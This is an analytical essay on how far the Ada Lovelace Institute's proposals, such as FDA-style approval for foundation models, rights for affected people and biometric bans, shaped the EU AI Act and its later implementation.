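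The Institute based its certification recommendation on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and the riskiest medical devices before companies can sell them. *Safe before sale* (2023), the Institute's paper behind this comparison, did not appear until December, the month of the political deal on the Act. The briefing had cited it as forthcoming, so the Institute gave negotiators its recommendation before publishing the supporting research.

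Merlin Stein, a doctoral student at Oxford, wrote the paper with Dunlop. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 20 people: three from leading AI companies, two from firms that evaluate or audit AI, nine from civil society, and six experts on medical software, including former FDA leaders.

They explain the FDA's process with the invented example of software that guides a robotic arm to a vein to draw blood. The developer first agrees with the FDA on what its trial must show. It then tests the software in 15 facilities, with 50 patients in each, and aims for 98% accuracy. The FDA reviews the results, can inspect the company, and continues to monitor the software after approval. The developer has a strong incentive to cooperate because it cannot sell the product without approval.

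Stein and Dunlop found that approval works best at a point where a risk is identifiable but has not yet spread. That point is easy to find for the blood-taking software, because everyone knows what a failure would look like, but much harder to find for a foundation model. Their example is criminals using GPT-4 to write code for phishing, which tricks people into giving away personal data. The danger might have arisen during training, when the model learned to write code, or after release, when anyone could ask it for help.

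They therefore proposed starting with light requirements. Developers would open their models to outside testing and share what they knew, and regulators would set fixed thresholds only after agreeing on good tests. A model would need a second approval before anyone used it in a high-risk area. The plan is sensible but more modest than the briefing's demand that developers prove safety before sale. In 2023 a notified body could have checked a developer's documents and quality controls, but it had no agreed test for whether a general-purpose model was safe.

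The paper gives other reasons for caution. The FDA accepts more uncertainty about medical software than about drugs, and relies more on monitoring it after release. Only about 2% of stand-alone medical software is in Class III, the high-risk group to which the Institute compared foundation models. A multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large companies. The FDA also depends on outside experts, and around a quarter of its advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period.

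Stein and Dunlop suggested remedies for some of these problems. They pointed to the European Medicines Agency's office for helping smaller firms, whose approval rate rose from 40% in 2016 to 89% in 2020. To protect regulators' independence, Stein and Dunlop proposed mandatory fees from AI companies, similar to the fees that fund about half of the FDA's budget. This would partly address the problem of developers choosing and paying their own assessors.

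They acknowledged that their sample was small, that many of the interviewees may already have favoured an FDA model, and that the proposal was far from ready to use. They did not know whether anyone could recall a foundation model as the FDA recalls a drug. They also wrote that they were not trying to establish whether the FDA's approach was the best one, although they recommended approval before sale.

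Other researchers doubted that the comparison held for foundation models. The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, concluded in January that FDA methods translate best to finished applications, because it is easier to check whether these are safe and do their job. For foundation models, it warned of "potentially intractable challenges". Sarah Myers West of AI Now had been interviewed for *Safe before sale* and had also reviewed it. In *An FDA for AI*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) also saw reasons why a simple version of approval might be a poor fit for the most advanced models, including the difficulty of defining the product. Stein and Dunlop had used Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA as a source.

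### The case against stricter rules

Open-source developers had the most to lose from staged release, because it would stop them from publishing a model until a regulator was satisfied. According to the Institute's briefing, some wanted to comply with only parts of Article 28b. Engler and Renda had gone further in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (CEPS, 2022). They would have exempted anyone who put an AI system online as free and open-source software, and asked providers of general-purpose models only for "soft commitments".

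Engler and Renda agreed with the Institute that the Commission had wrongly assumed that a single company was behind each system. But they wanted to discourage firms from building high-risk systems on models they could access only through an API, because those firms would be selling systems they could not fully observe. On this view, an open model may be safer for a hospital's supplier because the supplier can examine it. The Institute was more worried that nobody could withdraw a dangerous model already in circulation.

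The Institute replied to the open-source developers that volunteers had built few of the models in question. Usually only large companies have the resources to train one from scratch, and they often earn money from an "open" model indirectly, for example by selling services around it. The Institute also reported an argument that an exemption would hurt small firms, because whoever adapted an exempt model would have to meet the requirements alone. This is a good argument against a blanket exemption, but it doesn't show that a non-profit project could afford certification. Such projects would have depended on the AI Office's willingness to exempt them.

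Industry did not reject regulation outright. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reports that industry leaders joined regulators in 2023 to call for stronger standards, and that major AI companies agreed in principle at the British summit to have some models tested before release. The harder question was whether the law should compel companies to take such steps.

In November 2023, with the trilogues near their end, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself, so the Act should regulate applications. Developers would follow codes of conduct, which the three governments called "mandatory self-regulation", and publish "model cards" describing each model's capabilities and limitations. There would be no penalties at first. Mistral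 in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both prominent companies in the field, stood to benefit from lighter rules.

The three governments were right that the same model can be harmless in a video game and dangerous in a hospital. But the hospital's supplier may be unable to retrain the model or see its training data, the same problem that Edwards had identified in Article 52a. A model card would help the supplier only if the developer disclosed serious faults, and without penalties the developer would have little reason to disclose them. Still, because the EU's three most populous countries supported the paper, even Article 28b was in doubt, and there was little chance that the Council would accept the Institute's demand for outside certification.

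## How much of what the Institute asked for is in the law?

The final Act uses some of the Institute's vocabulary and grants individuals several of the rights the Institute wanted, though these usually cover fewer organisations or fewer systems than it proposed. The Act requires almost none of the outside checks before sale that the Institute called for in 2023.

The table compares eleven demands with the Act as adopted in 2024, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The wording in most rows comes from the European Commission's online edition of the Act, in particular its pages *Article 3*, *Article 6*, *Article 27* and *Article 86*. The wording of Articles 25 and 26 comes from the Council of the EU's official text.

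| Demand | Article | What the law has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the "user" the "deployer" | 3(4) | The new word, with nearly the same definition | Met |
| Define "affected persons" | 3 | The term, without a definition | Partly met |
| Sort systems by "reasonably foreseeable purpose" | 3(12) | The provider's "intended purpose" | Not met |
| No filter for systems in high-risk areas | 6(3) | A filter with four conditions | Not met |
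| No escape from responsibility by disclaimer | 25(2) | A narrower escape | Partly met |
| Regular impact evaluations by deployers | 26(5), 27(2) | Monitoring and updates, at no fixed intervals | Partly met |
| Rights assessment before deployment | 27 | A duty for public services, lenders and some insurers | Partly met |
| Right to complain to a national authority | 85 | A right for any person or organisation | Met |
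| New right to go to court | 85 | Existing remedies only | Not met |
| Right to an explanation | 86 | A right covering some decisions | Partly met |
| A central, well-funded AI Office | 3(47) | An office inside the Commission, with no levy to fund it | Partly met |

### Rights for the people affected

Article 27 requires some organisations to assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty falls on public bodies, on private firms that provide public services, and on anyone using AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. Most private employers are outside these groups, so a council that uses AI to sort job applicants must do the assessment, but a supermarket using the same software need not. The Institute had used CV-sorting as one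 of its own examples of why affected people needed protection.

In the assessment, the council must describe how and how often it will use the software, which groups it may affect, what harm they may suffer, who will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form. But Article 27 does not require the council to consult any applicants, and in similar cases the council may rely on an assessment already made by the software's provider. The article also does not specify what the authority must do with a worrying result, which is the gap Edwards had warned about in 2022.

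The right to complain is broader than the one the Institute requested. According to *Article 85*, a copy of the provision published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain, so a digital rights group can do so without first finding a victim. The authority must take the complaint into account in its market surveillance and follow its own procedures, but it is less clear what the complainant gets in return. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority must tell complainants the outcome, and they can go to court if it ignores them. The Institute had supported the Parliament's plan for a judicial remedy in the Act itself, but the final text relies on remedies in other laws, which the European Commission's *Recital 170* describes as already effective.

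The right to an explanation also matters, because a complaint is of little use to someone who does not know what went wrong. Article 86 lets people ask a deployer what part a high-risk system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

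That last condition excludes many cases, because the GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), describes a case in which an algorithm judged an Austrian woman too financially unreliable for a phone contract. The EU's Court of Justice held that the company had to explain how it had reached that result. Article 86 probably adds most where a person makes the final decision with a machine's help, as when a recruiter works from a ranked list.

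The Institute also wanted affected people to be able to sue as a group. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws that consumer organisations can enforce through collective actions. This helps borrowers and shoppers but does much less for job applicants and benefit claimants, who are not acting as consumers.

### What counts as high-risk

All of these rights except the right to complain apply only to high-risk systems, so the filter in Article 6 is one of the Institute's more important defeats. A system in a listed area is exempt from the requirements if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions, and the provider decides whether its own system qualifies. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

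The damage is smaller than the Institute feared in 2023, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, which software that ranks job applicants almost inevitably does. Software that only puts their CVs into a common layout could be exempt, and there is no obvious reason to subject it to the full requirements. A provider that claims the exemption must also document its reasoning, register the system, and show the documents to an authority on request. However, the Act does not require anyone to check every classification, so the authority still has to notice that one looks wrong.

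The Institute also did not get the change it wanted to the high-risk list. As in the 2021 draft, Article 7 lets the Commission add uses only within the eight existing areas, so adding a new area requires new legislation.

The law also kept the concept of "intended purpose", which matters because a system's maker can limit its duties with a disclaimer. If an employer starts using a general chatbot to rank applicants, then under the Council of the EU's text of Article 25 the employer has changed the system's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's maker must normally help with information and technical access, but not if it has "clearly specified" that nobody is to turn its product into a high-risk system.

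This is close to the loophole that the Institute wanted closed. It leaves the employer, like Edwards's government department in 2022, responsible for a system it may be unable to examine. The Act's loophole is narrower than the Council's old Article 4c in one respect, because the makers of general-purpose models have separate duties that a disclaimer does not remove, including providing documentation to firms that build on their models.

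### Biometrics

The Institute asked for bans on emotion recognition and on sorting people by their bodily features, and Article 5 includes part of each. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, but the police and border guards may use it. It also bans systems that infer certain traits from biometric data, such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation. The second ban covers the system for detecting sexuality from faces that the Institute had compared to phrenology.

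The ban on facial recognition still covers only live identification by police in public places, with much the same exceptions as in the 2021 draft. Identification after the event is high-risk but legal, and so is much private use. The law does not include the Institute's "reinforced proportionality test" as such, though police generally need approval from a court or an independent authority.

The Act does, however, ban building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. Clearview AI, the Institute's main example, built its product this way. The Institute had instead proposed to stop Clearview by banning what the police do with its product.

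### General-purpose models

In late 2023 the Institute wanted binding rules for these models above all, and the Act includes them despite objections from France, Germany and Italy. Every provider must document its model, give information to the firms that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. Providers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

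The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which leaves the room for judgement that the Institute wanted. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. They may learn this before training ends, so the rule is fairly close to the Institute's demand for notice at the start of a large training run.

The compromise dropped certification and staged release. No outside body has to approve a general-purpose model before its release, however powerful the model is. The provider carries out or arranges the tests itself, though the AI Office can demand information and run its own evaluations. Open-source models are exempt from much of the documentation unless they pose systemic risk, whereas the Institute had wanted the AI Office to grant exemptions case by case.

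Dropping certification in 2023 was probably right. Without an agreed test for whether a model was safe, a certificate might have falsely reassured people. Dropping staged release is harder to defend, because watching how a small group uses a model does not require such a test.

### Was the compromise worth passing?

On 30 January 2024, three days before the member states' ambassadors voted on the AI Act, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) published a statement by Michael Birtwistle, an associate director. He called the text "not perfect" but "a workable, pragmatic compromise", and described it as the first serious attempt to reduce the risks of general-purpose models. He also argued that it would not hold back innovation, since businesses would gain from knowing that the technology they bought was safe.

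Birtwistle's main argument in the statement was that blocking or delaying the Act until 2025 or later would put the EU "back to square one" and let the biggest companies carry on without safeguards. This was a realistic worry because European elections were due in June. The Future Society, another AI policy institute, also called for swift approval.

Birtwistle wanted national governments to go further than the bans, "as allowed in the Act". The Act expressly allows stricter national laws on remote biometric identification, and national laws that protect workers better. It does not generally allow member states to set stricter rules, so Veale and Borgesius's worry about maximum harmonisation remains for other uses of AI.

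Rights groups were more critical. On the day of the ambassadors' vote, AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act about to finally become law?* (2024) welcomed the rights assessments and complaints but criticised the exceptions for national security, law enforcement and migration. In April, a coalition of digital, human rights and social justice groups issued a joint statement, published by AlgorithmWatch as *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). The exceptions are a serious fault, because a wrong decision by the police or a border agency can deprive someone of their liberty. In its statement, the Institute acknowledged "legitimate concerns" but did not name them.

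Industry had the opposite complaints. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, said that many of the rules were still unclear and could slow the roll-out of AI. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued in *EU Clinches Deal on Landmark AI Act* (2023) that legislators should have "hit pause" until they understood what they were regulating. He thought bad laws were usually harder to fix than bad technology.

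Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who voted for the Act, shared Edwards's doubt that product safety rules suit a technology that keeps changing, according to Science|Business' *As the AI Act becomes law, concern about its impact spreads*. He worried that developers would often not know how to comply, while Edwards was concerned about the people their products are used on.

### What happened after 2024

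In early 2024, Connor Dunlop described his next priorities in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Connor Dunlop from the Ada Lovelace Institute*. They all concerned weak points of the compromise.

One was the code of practice, which spells out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. Dunlop expected a voluntary code led by industry, and thought that companies would put their commercial interests ahead of safety at critical moments. He wanted all relevant stakeholders to help write the code and the EU to make it binding through secondary legislation. The code published in July 2025 was voluntary, but independent experts had drafted it with civil society groups taking part, so it was less industry-led than he had expected. Most of the leading developers signed it, but Meta refused. The Act's duties still bind Meta, but it has to find its own way to show that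 it complies.

He also repeated the Institute's call for a well-funded AI Office and wanted it to have staff able to evaluate models independently. The Office is legally a function of the Commission, so it competes with the Commission's other work for funds. The advisory forum is a little closer to what the Institute wanted. Civil society groups have seats there alongside industry, and Dunlop hoped it could also gather the views of affected people. But it is not the standing citizens' panel the Institute had proposed. The forum can also comment on the Commission's requests for technical standards, and Article 40 calls for balanced representation among those who write them. Neither provision gives civil society groups the time and money that Galvagna found they lacked.

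The third priority was the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to get compensation. Dunlop wanted legislators to resume work on it and settle who has to prove what, and whether people could claim for immaterial harm. Instead, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised Product Liability Directive covers software, but only for injury, damaged property and lost data. An applicant rejected by a biased system has suffered none of these, and must rely on discrimination law and the GDPR.

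The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. Authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025. About a year after the bans began, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them.

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment of July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, the delay covers the article that determines which systems are high-risk. The rights assessments are therefore delayed too, and the right to an explanation probably has nothing to apply to until the rules start. The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on the filter by 2 February 2026, but its *Guidelines on the classification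 of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft open for comment that July.

Birtwistle's warning about delay has partly come true even though the Act passed, because the job applicant is still waiting for most of the protection the Institute sought in 2022. But the bans and the rules for general-purpose models have already taken effect, which would not have happened if lawmakers had started again in 2025.

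### Whose demands were they?

The word "deployer" is the closest match between the Institute's proposals and the law. The Institute asked for it in March 2022, and the Parliament adopted it 15 months later. But the Commission had already written about "deployers" in its 2020 white paper on AI, so legislators could have taken the word from there.

Many groups called for rights for affected people. By AlgorithmWatch's count, 123 organisations signed the civil society statement of November 2021, which came four months before the Institute's 18 recommendations. The Institute cited that statement in its briefing and thanked outside reviewers of an early version of the briefing, including Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska of EDRi, Daniel Leufer of Access Now, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute. The groups could have influenced one another, and dividing the credit would be artificial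 because all of them were making the same demand to the same legislators.

BEUC says that it, too, "successfully called for" the right to an explanation, and points to its own paper for the trilogues. That account is not independent evidence either. On collective action, BEUC's request is much closer to the final text than the Institute's. The Institute had asked only for a general right to collective action, but BEUC had published a paper in 2022 on adding the AI Act to the directive on collective actions, which Article 110 does.

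The proposals that the Institute presented as new did worse. It called regular impact evaluations "a novel approach", but the law sets no schedule for them. Some of the other proposals that failed were not really the Institute's own ideas. Its trilogue briefing attributes the proposal for a benchmarking institute to the Parliament's industry committee, and describes outside audits of foundation models as among the most widely suggested policies in the field.

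None of this rules out influence. An adviser may change a sentence after a conversation that leaves no public record, and Dunlop was in Brussels for the final talks. Computer Weekly reported on the 18 recommendations, but trade press coverage doesn't show that they changed any votes. Better evidence would be an amendment that cites the Institute, or a negotiator's account of where a particular wording came from. Neither Birtwistle, in the statement, nor Dunlop, in the interview, claimed any provision as the Institute's work. When asked about working alongside the fund's other grantees, Dunlop talked mostly about what the Institute had learned from them, including how to lobby.
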